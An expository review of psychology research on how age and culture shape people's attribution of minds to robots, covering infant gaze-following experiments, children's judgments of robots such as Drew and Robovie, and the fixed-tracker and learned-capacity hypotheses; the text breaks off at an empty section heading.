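# How age and culture shape the attribution of minds to machines

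## What it means to attribute a mind, and the two hypotheses

Attributing a mind to something means judging that it has mental states, such as beliefs, wishes, feelings or sensations, or treating it as if it does. People routinely attribute minds to one another, and most also attribute them to dogs. Many do the same with robots, smart speakers and chatbots, though to different extents that vary with age and culture. Psychologists have studied such differences since the 1920s, at first by asking children about the sun, stones and clouds.

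Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, introduced a cartoon robot named Drew to children aged 4 to 13 and, in a separate experiment, to adults in the United States. They asked whether Drew could feel angry, afraid, hungry or happy. If the answer was yes, they asked whether he could feel that way a teeny bit, a little bit or a lot. On a scale from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot", the children's answers averaged 1.75 and the adults' 0.34. It would not be unusual for a child to say that Drew can be a little afraid, or for an adult to say that he can't.

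This difference could have several explanations. The adult may have learned something about robots that the child hasn't yet. They may mean different things by "afraid". The child may be playing along with a story. Or perhaps Drew's face affects them both equally, but only the adult habitually overrides that reaction. Reinecke and colleagues reasoned that if children and adults disagree about the moral standing of artificial minds, such beliefs are probably "malleable and learned". That is a natural reading, but it doesn't specify what people learn or establish that the adult's answer is right.

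### Attributing a mind and understanding one

Mind attribution overlaps with anthropomorphism and theory of mind. Anthropomorphism is ascribing human characteristics, mental or otherwise, to something that is not human. Seeing a face in the front of a car is anthropomorphism, but it does not attribute a mind to the car. Thinking that a colleague is bored does attribute a mind, but it is not anthropomorphism because the colleague is human. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by ascribing mental states, for example by explaining that someone is looking in a drawer because she wants her keys and thinks they are there.

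The usual test of that ability in children is the false-belief task, which checks whether a child understands that someone can hold a false belief. In the best-known version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away. While she is gone, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who says "in the basket" has understood that Sally believes something false, while one who says "in the box" has answered from where the marble really is. Most children answer correctly from about age four or five.

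Sally is a doll, and nobody takes a correct answer as a sign that the child thinks dolls have beliefs. Children can reason fluently about a mind they are only pretending is there, which is a persistent difficulty for anyone who interviews them about robots.

### Agency and experience

The adults who denied Drew feelings rated him much higher on self-control, memory, communication and planning, giving him 1.79 out of 3, compared with 2.19 from the children. Asking whether a machine has a mind therefore combines at least two questions: whether it can feel, and whether it has capacities such as memory and planning.

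Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, found this split with a large online survey. They chose eighteen mental capacities and thirteen characters: seven living humans, from a fetus to the respondent, plus a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot. Each survey covered one capacity and compared all 78 pairs of characters, asking for instance whether a girl of five is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. From 2,399 completed surveys, they averaged the ratings for each character and worked out which capacities rose and fell together across the characters. They then used principal components analysis to look for a few dimensions underlying these correlations.

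The ratings varied along two dimensions: experience, which covers capacities for feeling such as hunger, fear, pain and joy, and agency, which covers thinking, planning, remembering and self-control. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and agency for 8 per cent, so a single scale from "no mind" to "full mind" would have captured most of it. The second dimension matters because a single scale misplaces some characters. Respondents gave God much agency and little experience, and a five-month-old infant the reverse, according to the *Harvard Gazette*'s *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007). The robot got some agency and little experience, in Reinecke and colleagues' summary. Respondents also thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death, and found it more painful to imagine harming those with more experience.

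Some details of the study are reasons for caution. The robot was Kismet, a robotic head, and the description respondents received, reproduced in the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), was hardly neutral. It included the claim that Kismet "delivers his own signals back" through gaze, facial expression and babbling. The respondents were mostly white, Christian and about thirty years old on average, which is a narrow base for claims about people in general. The two dimensions also partly overlap. Hunger belongs almost wholly to experience and self-control to agency, but consciousness and thought load heavily on both.

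Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*. They replicated the survey's results but pointed out that its respondents had compared characters on one capacity at a time. When they instead asked each person about forty capacities of a single character, such as a beetle or a robot, the answers formed three clusters: body (hunger, pain), heart (embarrassment, pride, guilt) and mind (memory, seeing, pursuing a goal). They concluded that agency and experience describe how people compare beings, but that people divide up mental life itself differently. The two-part scheme is still more convenient for comparing views of a robot with views of a person or a dog.

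### Childhood animism and cultural animism

In *The Child's Conception of the World* (1929), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the classic account of how mind attribution changes with age. He described childhood animism, the tendency of young children to treat inanimate things as alive or aware, and divided it into four stages. Children first take everything to be conscious, then only things that can move, then only things that move of their own accord, and finally only animals.

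Piaget worried that his questions would suggest answers to children. Asking "What makes the sun move?", for example, implies that something does. So he varied his questions in free conversation and compared the answers with what children asked unprompted. One boy of six and a half saw a ball roll towards someone and asked, "Does it know you're there?" When told that dead leaves are dead, he objected that they move with the wind. But Piaget admitted that observation alone often can't separate belief from play, as when a child who thinks he is alone asks a road roller whether it has flattened all the big stones.

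Later psychologists mostly reproduced Piaget's findings but disputed what they meant. Gelman, Spelke and Meck (1983), in *What Preschoolers Know About Animate and Inanimate Objects*, raised three objections. Piaget had asked about the sun, moon and wind, which children hardly know and which do seem to move by themselves. He had asked about thinking and willing, which small children may not yet understand. And a question like "Does the sun know where it is going?" is so odd that a child may take it as an invitation to play. The researchers instead asked sixteen children aged three and four about a person, a doll and a rock. The children almost never made mistakes about the person or the rock. On whether a doll can feel sad, think or make a wish, the three-year-olds answered correctly 71 per cent of the time and the four-year-olds 86 per cent. The children said they could kiss and hug a doll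 but it could not kiss or hug them.

The sample was only sixteen children, but the result is hard to reconcile with a stage at which children think everything is conscious. It does not settle how children think about robots. Robots are unfamiliar to most children and seem to move by themselves, which makes them more like Piaget's example of the sun than like a doll.

Cultural animism is a tradition in which objects, places or natural things can have a spirit or soul. Unlike childhood animism, which Piaget saw as a confusion that children grow out of, it is held, practised and passed on by adults. The spirit need not be anything like a human mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a person may regard a river or a machine as spiritually significant without giving it a human psychology. Someone's belief that a doll has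 a soul is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that they believe it feels pain.

### Three causes of anthropomorphism

Neither kind of animism explains why the same adult pleads with a printer one day and treats it as office equipment the next. *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three causes to explain when people anthropomorphise and when they don't. One concerns knowledge and two concern motives.

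The first cause is knowledge of humans. People use what they know about themselves and other people to make sense of things they don't understand, and they are more likely to do so when something reminds them of humans. For robots, such reminders include a human shape, a voice, gestures and even apparent membership of one's own group, according to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*. The second cause is the wish to predict. Treating a thing as if it had intentions is one way to guess what it will do next, so people should do this more with an erratic machine that matters to them than with a dull and reliable one. The third cause is the wish for company. People who lack connection with others should be more likely to find it in things.

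Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo meant the theory to cover differences of age and culture too. A five-year-old has had years of practice with people and perhaps an afternoon with a robot, so what the child knows about people will come to mind first. An adult who knows how machines work can also draw on that knowledge. The motives may also vary between lonely and sociable people, or between societies.

### Three things that could vary

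Two people may disagree about whether a robot has a mind because they detect different cues, have different concepts of a mind, or judge differently what kind of thing the robot is.

Cue detection covers fast responses to signs of an agent, such as self-propelled movement, gaze or timely replies. Freire and colleagues describe a classic animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers see pursuit, conflict, fear and escape in the movements of simple geometric shapes. Viewers can see these things without believing that the shapes have feelings.

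A person's concept of a mind is their understanding of what thinking, wanting and fearing are, and which of these go together. In *The Development of Conceptual Representations of Mental Life*, Weisman (2019) distinguishes this concept from how people apply it to particular beings and objects, and found that both develop considerably in American children between the ages of four and nine. The concept may also vary with culture. The psychologist Angeline Lillard warned that researchers had based their account of everyday psychology mainly on Americans of European descent, and noted reported differences between American ideas of the mind and those on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll.

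A kind judgment is a considered answer about whether a type of thing, such as a robot, can think or feel. The questions about Drew mostly measured kind judgments. Drew's story was shown on a tablet, with no robot in the room to turn its head or answer back, so there were few cues to trigger cue detection. We can therefore learn a good deal from the gap between 1.75 and 0.34 about what children and adults think of robots, but not much about how either would react to a real one.

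### The two hypotheses

According to the fixed-tracker hypothesis, people attribute minds using an evolved detector whose response to given cues barely changes with experience. The evolutionary part of the hypothesis comes from the study of religion. Freire and colleagues recount that Justin Barrett, following Stewart Guthrie, argued that humans have an over-sensitive device for detecting agents because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is far less harmful than mistaking a predator for a bush. If missing a predator is a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, reacting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 101, so a detector could be wrong nearly every time it reacts and still be useful.

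However, evolution could equally have produced an over-sensitive detector that experience tunes. The fixed-tracker hypothesis adds the claim that experience hardly changes the detector. The hypothesis still allows for variation, because people may meet machines that give off different cues, and they may learn to say "it's only a robot" while the detector responds as before.

According to the learned-capacity hypothesis, people learn from experience and from others which things have minds and which signs indicate a mind. The hypothesis requires that experience change how strongly people treat each sign as evidence of a mind. Infants may still be born with a preference for faces or for self-moving things, and then learn which of these are worth their attention.

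| | Fixed-tracker hypothesis | Learned-capacity hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | Respond early to movement, gaze and timely replies, whatever they have met before | May start with some biases, but respond differently after different experience |
| Age | Stated answers change; the response to the same cues hardly does | Answers and responses both change as experience accumulates |
| Teaching | Changes what people say about machines and leaves the pull of the cues in place | Changes judgments and, with enough practice, the response to the cues |
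| Culture | Beliefs and manners differ; the same cues work everywhere | Answers and responses both differ where people live with different machines or hear different things about them |

Much of the difference between the columns concerns cue detection. Both hypotheses could explain Japanese and American adults giving different answers on a questionnaire, or a class of children changing its mind after a lesson. A change in people's fast responses to identical cues would be much harder for the fixed-tracker hypothesis to explain. Age is a weak test because children mature as well as learn, and today's adults did not grow up with today's machines.

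### Change and recalibration

Recalibration is a change in mind attribution that makes it more accurate. Even clear proof of learning would not show that recalibration had occurred. Suppose a teacher tells a class that robots have no feelings, and the next day every child denies feelings to every robot. The lesson has changed the children's judgments, but whether it has made them more accurate depends on whether any robot has feelings, and there is no agreed test for that.

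Some attributions are easier to check, mainly those about agency. Researchers can find out whether a robot detects that someone has entered the room, whether a smart speaker stores anything from yesterday's conversation, or whether a hidden operator is supplying a machine's clever replies. Children have recalibrated, at least on these points, if they learn to say yes about machines that have the ability in question and no about those that don't. If they have only learned to say no more often, they will be right about some machines and wrong about others.

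## How infants and young children respond to a machine's movement and gaze

Infants can't say whether a robot has a mind, so researchers watch where they look. Many experiments rely on gaze following, the tendency to look where someone else is looking, which appears at around five or six months. Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010), in *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants*, point out that adults turn to see what a person has turned towards, but not when a swivel chair spins or a teapot rotates. If infants are similarly selective, they may follow the turns only of things they think can see.

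Psychologists distinguish a lean reading of such behaviour from a rich one. On the lean reading, a turning head is a cue that draws an infant's attention to one side, and the infant need not understand that anyone is seeing anything. On the rich reading, the infant turns because she thinks the other is looking at something, and so attributes at least a simple mental state. Both readings predict that a baby will turn left when her mother does. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (Silverstein, Feng and colleagues, 2021) adds that evidence for a lean mechanism can make the rich reading unnecessary but can't refute it, because an infant who learned to follow gaze through simple rewards may also understand that others see.

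### A furry object that answers

Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow*, tested 83 twelve-month-olds, most of them with an object designed not to resemble any familiar animal. It was the size of a dog and had brown fur, a bulge at one end and no distinct body parts. It contained a beeper and a light, and experimenters behind a curtain could turn it with a hidden handle. One version had eyes, a nose and ears, and another had only a hole through which the light shone.

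Each baby spent a minute facing the object. For some babies, it beeped when they made a sound and flashed when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as much, but at times unrelated to what they did. A separate group faced an adult stranger who answered them with murmurs and winks. The object or stranger then turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps and stayed there for about eight seconds. The researchers repeated this four times, counted each baby's looks in the direction of the turn and subtracted looks in the opposite direction. They analysed results from 80 of the infants.

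| What the infant faced | Infants | Average score | Infants who looked more in the direction of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive adult | 15 | 1.62 | 10 |
| Responsive object with a face | 13 | 1.54 | 10 |
| Responsive object without a face | 20 | 1.35 | 14 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 13 | 1.18 | 8 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | 19 | −0.46 | 6 |

Only the last score was not reliably different from zero. Infants followed the turns of a furry lump as readily as those of a person, provided that the lump had a face or had responded to them. This rules out the simplest lean account, that babies look wherever any large object turns. The object that infants did not reliably follow had the same shape and fur as the other furry objects and turned in the same way.

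Adults reacted to the same cues. When Johnson showed them the object, they offered explanations such as "Maybe it wanted me to talk to it" for the three versions that infants followed, but none did so for the faceless version that didn't respond. This fits the fixed-tracker hypothesis, which predicts that people respond to the same cues at twelve months and in adulthood. However, one-year-olds may have learned these cues from a year of interacting with people, who have faces and respond to them.

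Johnson and colleagues thought infants were following things that seemed to have intentions, but accepted that their results did not settle the debate between the lean and rich readings. Their measure was also lenient, because it counted any look to the correct side of the object, even if the baby's eyes never reached the lamp.

### A robot that answers somebody else

Meltzoff and colleagues set a stricter test, in which infants had to look at the target itself. They also wanted to know whether a baby could learn that a robot was worth following merely by watching it with somebody else. They sat 64 eighteen-month-olds opposite a metallic humanoid robot, 50 centimetres tall, and assigned sixteen to each of four conditions:

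- **Game:** An experimenter and the robot interacted for less than two minutes. She asked where its tummy was and it touched its torso. She raised an arm and it copied her, and later she copied its movements.
- **Still adult:** The robot made the same movements, but the experimenter did not respond.
- **Mismatch:** Both of them moved, but the experimenter went through her part in reverse order, so their actions did not fit together.
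- **Motionless robot:** The experimenter talked and gestured to a robot that did nothing.

The experimenter then left the room, and the robot turned its head four times, each time towards one of two colourful objects. Thirteen of the sixteen infants who had watched the game looked at least once at the object the robot had turned to, compared with seven in the still-adult condition, nine in the mismatch condition and three who had watched the motionless robot. Across the four turns, only infants who had seen the game followed the robot more often than chance.

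The robot looked the same and made the same head turns in every condition, so its appearance can't explain the differences. Meltzoff and colleagues concluded that infants had used the game as evidence that the robot could see. But the clearest contrast is between the game and the motionless robot, and those conditions also differed in whether the robot had moved beforehand. With sixteen infants per group, a gap as wide as thirteen to nine would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. What infants have seen a robot do clearly affects whether they follow its gaze, but it is less certain that the social part made the difference.

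Meltzoff and colleagues suggest that infants weigh evidence in a roughly Bayesian way, starting with an expectation about whether a thing can see and revising it after each observation. Suppose a baby starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a robot can see, and that a robot that can see is eight times as likely to copy an adult's arm movement as one that can't. After watching the robot copy the adult, the baby should put the odds at 2 to 1.

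The baby could learn this much about a particular robot under either the fixed-tracker or the learned-capacity hypothesis. The value of eight is more or less built in under the fixed-tracker hypothesis, whereas under the learned-capacity hypothesis she acquired it from experience and would have a different value if she had been raised differently. The experiment therefore counts against a detector that reacts to a head turn regardless of what came before, but not against one that also tracks timely replies.

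If the infants made this inference, they credited the robot with replies that came from a person. An operator in the next room was watching and triggering the robot's movements. The set-up fooled adults in a pilot study, who thought the robot had sensors that let it respond to the experimenter.

### Turning and seeing

Following gaze does not require understanding sight. Silverstein and colleagues describe how Nagai and colleagues taught a robot to follow a person's gaze. An experimenter held up an object and looked at it, and the robot turned its head. If the object did not end up in the centre of the robot's view, the program randomly changed the connections in the robot's neural network. Over many rounds, the robot learned to turn the right way, first for sideways shifts of gaze and later for shifts up and down.

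Silverstein and colleagues looked for the same sequence in infants, using photographs of a face in which only the eyes changed direction. The 20 six-month-olds followed neither sideways nor vertical shifts, while the 40 twelve-month-olds and 20 eighteen-month-olds followed only sideways ones. Of the time they spent looking at the four objects, twelve-month-olds spent 34 per cent on the correct one when the eyes moved sideways and 18 per cent when they moved up or down. If infants followed gaze because they knew that people see things, they should follow shifts in both directions.

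The infants matched the robot only partly, since even the oldest had not reached its later stage. The visibility of the eye movements is unlikely to fully explain the infants' results. Sideways movements are easier to see because they expose more of the white of the eye, but infants did worst with upward glances, which expose more white than downward ones.

There is also some direct evidence that experience can change how infants respond to a cue. Johnson and colleagues report that Corkum and Moore used conditioning to train eight- and nine-month-olds who did not yet follow gaze, with partial success. This is closer to the evidence the learned-capacity hypothesis needs than anything in the robot experiment, although the cue was a person's head turn.

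Other results favour the rich reading, at least when the gazer is a person. Moll and Tomasello (2004) found that twelve-month-olds follow an adult's gaze behind a barrier, even when they have to move to see what is there. Several studies cited by Meltzoff and colleagues also found that infants of twelve to eighteen months tend not to follow a person whose eyes are closed or whose view is blocked. If a turning head merely drew the baby's attention to one side, closed eyes or a blindfold would be unlikely to matter. The experiments with Johnson's object and Meltzoff's robot did not include blindfolds or barriers, so the case for the rich reading is weaker for machines.

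Gaze following also does not reliably indicate how well an infant understands gaze. *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze* (Beier and Spelke, 2012) cites a study by Brune and Woodward in which the two were unrelated in ten-month-olds.

### Following a robot without learning from it

In *The power of human gaze on infant learning*, Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues (2013) showed twelve-month-olds videos in which a person or a robot looked at an object. The infants followed the gaze of both, but only the person's gaze led them to process the object more thoroughly and to prefer it. Looking at the object for longer without a person's gaze to direct them did not have the same effect.

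The same group also tested whether infants expect to find something where an agent is looking. The systematic review *Do the Eyes Have It* (2021) reports that twelve-month-olds reliably predicted that an object would appear where a person had looked, but not where a robot had. Ten-month-olds made no such prediction for either. In this task, infants began to treat a person's gaze differently from a robot's between ten and twelve months, which could reflect maturation or two more months of living with people.

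In *Can infants use robot gaze for object learning*, Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a robot that spoke as it looked, and twelve-month-olds did process the object more thoroughly. Speech may have made the robot seem more like someone trying to communicate, or it may have held the infants' attention better.

Older infants showed a similar difference between attending to a robot's gaze and understanding it. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of 32 infants as they watched a woman or a humanoid robot, Robovie, look towards or away from an object and then act on it. Infants looked most at the face of either agent, and initial eye contact made them look at it for longer. When the agent looked towards the object, infants found it about half a second sooner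 if the agent was human. Whether the agent looked towards the object or away from it made a difference only when the agent was human.

Manzi and colleagues suggest that infants may have a mechanism specialised for human gaze, or may have had no practice with robots. The first explanation would fit the fixed-tracker hypothesis, and the second would fit the learned-capacity hypothesis. They propose giving infants of different ages several sessions with robots to see whether their sensitivity to robot gaze increases. This would be a much better test than another comparison between a familiar kind of agent and an unfamiliar one.

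Infants find some robot actions easier to understand than others. In *Infants' Prediction of Humanoid Robot's Goal-Directed Action*, Manzi et al. (2022) found that 17-month-olds anticipated where both a person and a humanoid robot were reaching. Earlier studies, mostly with mechanical arms, had found no such anticipation for robots.

### What preschoolers think a robot likes

By age three, children can answer a question about what someone's gaze means. *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* (Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 58 Italian children aged three to five watched six short videos, three of a girl and three of the robot Robovie. In each video, the girl or robot faced the child for four seconds and then looked for six seconds at one of two objects, such as a flag and a broom. The researchers asked the children which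 object the girl or robot liked, and which one they liked themselves.

On average, the children chose the object the girl had looked at in 1.95 of the three videos, and the object the robot had looked at in 1.53. Guessing would have given 1.5. They inferred a preference from the girl's gaze fairly often, but apparently did not use the robot's gaze at all. Neither agent's gaze reliably affected which object the children themselves liked.

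In a questionnaire, the same children rated the robot's knowledge and positive feeling almost as high as the girl's (1.38 against 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2), though they credited it with less sensation. Their response to its gaze was therefore not due to a belief that it had no mind. A child can apparently say that a robot thinks and is happy without treating its gaze as a sign of what it wants.

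Adults who did the same task in an earlier study correctly identified what both the human and the robot preferred. The age difference was reversed for Drew, the cartoon robot whose feelings children accepted and adults mostly denied. Manzi and colleagues suggest that adults have more experience with robots, or that they treat a robot as a depiction of a character. If they treat it as a depiction, an adult can say what the robot likes much as she can say what Sally the doll believes. Robovie also can't move its eyes separately from its head, so the children had only a head turn as a cue.

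### Intentions in moving dots

Movement can suggest a mind even in something without a head or gaze. In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) tested whether people from very different societies see the same intentions in movement. To make the animations, pairs of German adults sat at computers in separate rooms, and each person used a mouse to steer an arrowhead around a shared screen. The researchers told them to chase, court, follow, guard, fight or play, and paid them when a third person correctly guessed which they were doing. The researchers kept the 24 clearest recordings. Twelve other German adults then identified the intention 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing among the six options.

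For children and for the comparison between cultures, the researchers used a simpler version with dots instead of arrowheads and only four intentions, which were chasing, following, fighting and playing. Participants watched twenty-second clips and chose between two descriptions, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Forty German adults chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, and twenty-three Shuar adults did so 79 per cent of the time. The Shuar live by hunting and growing crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shuar participants had seen computers on visits to the city but had hardly ever used one, and many were surprised to see dots moving on the screen. The two groups also made similar mistakes, most often choosing "playing" when it was wrong.

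German three-year-olds did no better than chance, while four-year-olds were right 64 per cent of the time and five-year-olds 63 per cent. Some of the children's difficulty probably came from the vocabulary. They scored only 40 per cent on chasing, and several asked what the German verb *verfolgen* meant.

The agreement between the adults is strong evidence that people widely share this ability. Barrett and colleagues suggest that evolution may have produced it, but call for tests in more cultures. Germans and Shuar could also have learned the same cues, since they have all spent their lives watching people and animals chase, fight and play. The task also supplied the descriptions, so participants could match a pattern of movement to a word without believing that a dot wanted anything. And because a person had steered every dot, participants were judging real human intentions. Their accuracy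 may not carry over to a machine that steers itself.

Research suggests that some body movements are easier to understand across cultures than others. In *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures*, Kreung participants in Cambodia watched Western point-light displays, which show a moving body as a few dots. They recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride more often than expected by chance, but not love.

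## What children say about the minds of robots

By age 9, children can explain at length why they think a robot has feelings, and can defend their answer when an adult questions it. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children met a robot, watched an adult mistreat it, and then talked about it for most of an hour. The children were 9, 12 and 15 years old, with 30 in each age group.

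### A robot in a closet

Each child spent fifteen minutes with Robovie, the humanoid robot that appeared in two of the gaze experiments. It greeted the child by name, shook hands and talked about the coral in an aquarium. It disagreed with the experimenter about where a piece of coral came from, and she came to agree with it. Later it complimented the child's shoes but wrongly called them orange, then apologised for seeing colours badly. It also played I Spy with the child and asked for a hug. Hidden operators controlled the robot throughout because it could not do all this by itself.

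In the middle of a game, a second experimenter walked in and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that it did matter and that the remark had hurt its feelings. At the closet door it added, "I'm scared of being in the closet."

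Of the children, 97 per cent had shaken hands with the robot and 94 per cent had hugged it. More than half had not corrected the mistake about their shoes. One explained, "I just sort of met him, don't want to like embarrass him." The first experimenter then interviewed each child for fifty minutes. The table gives the percentage of each age group who answered in the robot's favour.

| Question and answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
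|---|---|---|---|
| Is Robovie intelligent? Yes | 93 | 73 | 70 |
| Does Robovie have feelings? Yes | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| Can Robovie be sad? Yes | 70 | 73 | 46 |
| Can Robovie be your friend? Yes | 83 | 87 | 60 |
| Was it all right to put Robovie in the closet? No | 57 | 70 | 37 |
| Should Robovie get paid for teaching all day? Yes | 50 | 50 | 24 |
| Can a person own Robovie? No | 13 | 20 | 10 |

The fifteen-year-olds were the most sceptical. Kahn and colleagues stress that more than half of them still saw the robot as a mental, social and partly moral being. That is true of intelligence and friendship, but most of them did not say that Robovie had feelings or could be sad. Belief in the robot's agency seems to decline at an earlier age than belief in its experience. Between the ages of 9 and 12, the number of children who called Robovie intelligent fell from 28 to 22, while belief in its feelings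 held steady. The number who said it had feelings fell from 21 to 13 between 12 and 15, when the number who called it intelligent hardly fell. These are differences of six and eight children, so the order may not hold up in a larger sample.

The older children were also divided in a way the averages don't show. When the researchers grouped children by their answers to all the questions, one group of 25 attributed little to the robot on any measure. That group included 14 of the 30 fifteen-year-olds but only 11 of the 60 younger children. Another 12 fifteen-year-olds were in groups that rated Robovie highly as a mind and as a companion. Some teenagers seem to stop seeing the robot this way while others continue to, rather than all becoming slightly more doubtful.

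Children placed the robot between a person and a thing on the moral questions. Fifty-four per cent thought it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98 per cent for a person and none for a broom. The researchers also applied a stricter test for moral objections, in which a child had to call the act wrong, say it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and give a reason based on fairness or welfare. Thirty-one per cent met this test for the robot and 74 per cent for a person.

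Only 11 per cent of the children objected to people selling Robovie. But when the researchers described an Earth inhabited only by robots like Robovie, 63 per cent said it would be wrong for visiting aliens to sell it. Many children apparently thought that the robot's interests mattered but that human owners had a stronger claim.

Robovie had told the children that it had feelings, so they could judge it by more than its looks and movements. An adult had also told them, in effect, that it had none. The 60 per cent who credited Robovie with feelings therefore sided with the robot against an adult, after earlier watching it win an argument with one. Fewer children might have attributed feelings to a robot that never mentioned having them.

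Near the end of the interview, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that a person at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, and asked whether that child was right. Eighty-one per cent said no, although the child was right. Age made no difference to how many realised that a person was behind the robot's conversation, even though the fifteen-year-olds doubted its feelings more than the younger children did. Their greater scepticism apparently did not come from a better understanding of what the robot could do.

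### Neither living nor non-living

When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 per cent of the children said yes, 48 per cent said no, and 38 per cent would not choose. One child said, "He's like, he's half living, half not." Kahn and colleagues suggest, while warning that the idea is highly speculative, that people are coming to see robots as a new kind of being. They compare the question to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow, where someone might understand the question and still think neither answer fits.

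If children are forming such a category, they should attribute to robots a stable mixture of properties that no familiar kind of thing has. Several studies have found mixtures. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Jipson and Gelman in which four- and five-year-olds rarely attributed biological properties to a robot dog but did say that it could perceive and had psychological abilities. They also cite Scaife and van Duuren, who found that five-year-olds thought people had brains and robots didn't, while seven- and eleven-year-olds thought robots did too, but of a different sort.

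Mixed answers do not yet show that children have formed a new category, though. A child who thinks a bat is half bird and half mouse is unsure about bats and hasn't discovered a third kind of animal. Children can also be unsure what "living" means. *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* (Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2023) cites a study of children aged four to ten in which even the oldest did not reliably count plants as living things. Some of Kahn's nine-year-olds may have hesitated over the word as much as over the robot.

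Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, had already set out criteria for establishing a new category. Children's attributions would have to cut across the old categories and be sincere. Children should see the robot's abilities as doing what human ones do, even if they work differently, much as gills do for a fish what a nose does for a person. The attributions should also last into later life, perhaps in a more refined form, because a steady decline would suggest that children had been mistaken and were correcting themselves. Finally, children who grow up with more capable robots should be more inclined than earlier generations to see them this way.

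Kahn and colleagues interviewed no adults, so they could not say whether children's attributions of minds to robots last into adulthood. They suggested that adolescents may be more sceptical than people of any other age.

### Feelings decline more than planning

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom tested 415 children and 156 adults across four experiments, and the adults were more sceptical than the children on every question about a robot. In the first two experiments, Drew was a robot for some participants, a boy for others and a toy bear for the rest. Participants heard that a boy had pushed Drew to the ground or called him a mean name, and they rated how much this had hurt him on the same scale they used for his mental capacities.

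| | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Hurt by the push or insult | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults attributed most of a boy's agency to the robot, but no more feeling than they attributed to a toy bear. Children rated the robot's agency about as high as the boy's and attributed a good deal of feeling to it. But they also rated the bear's feelings at 1.25, almost a full point above the adults' rating of the bear and far above the adults' rating of the robot. The children's ratings of feeling for the robot and the bear differed by only half a point. Part of the gap between children and adults may therefore come from how children respond to any named character who gets pushed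 over in a story.

To trace the change through childhood, the third experiment had each of 148 children aged five to ten judge the boy, the robot and the bear. The researchers cut the list of capacities to four: telling right from wrong and self-control for agency, and hunger and fear for experience. The older the children were, the further the robot's ratings fell below the boy's. The estimated effect of age was −0.34 for experience and −0.22 for agency, with overlapping margins of error. In the fourth experiment, with another 151 children of the same ages, the two effects differed more clearly, at −0.32 for experience and −0.12 for agency. Between the ages of five and ten, children seem to learn to deny robots feelings in particular.

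As children get older, they stop attributing hunger and fear to robots faster than they stop attributing self-control. The adults' ratings show the same split, so we would expect this pattern if children were learning what adults around them believe about machines. A general decline in attributing minds with age would not obviously explain the difference. However, these were judgments about kinds, which can change with teaching under either hypothesis.

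The decline also undermines the idea of a new category, at least by Severson and Carlson's standard. Adults still attribute agency to robots but not feeling, and they could fit that combination into the existing category of machines. Some adults attribute more. Kahn and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,000 posts on discussion forums about AIBO, a robot dog, in which 60 per cent of members credited it with mental states, though only 12 per cent of the posts affirmed that it had moral standing. One member said the technology had first fascinated him, but he also called his AIBO a companion and part of the family. People who buy a robot dog and discuss it online are hardly typical, but they had lived with their robots, whereas Reinecke's adults had seen only a drawing.

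Children's moral judgments varied with their views of the robot's mind. Older children thought it more acceptable to push or insult a robot than younger children did. Across the boy, the robot and the bear, the amount of feeling a child attributed to a character predicted the child's moral judgment better than the amount of agency did, which is consistent with Gray, Gray and Wegner's survey of adults.

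Children can say that a robot matters without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment the researchers gave each child four tokens, which the child could exchange for a prize or share with a character. The child made this choice for the boy, the robot, the bear and a rock. The only reliable differences were that the boy and the robot each received more than the rock. The researchers had expected the boy to receive most, then the robot, then the bear and the rock, but the children did not reliably give the boy more than the robot, or the robot more than the bear. The results therefore don't show that children are especially concerned about robots. Older children gave less to everything except the boy, and children who attributed more of a mind to a character tended to give it more.

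### The look of the robot and the form of the question

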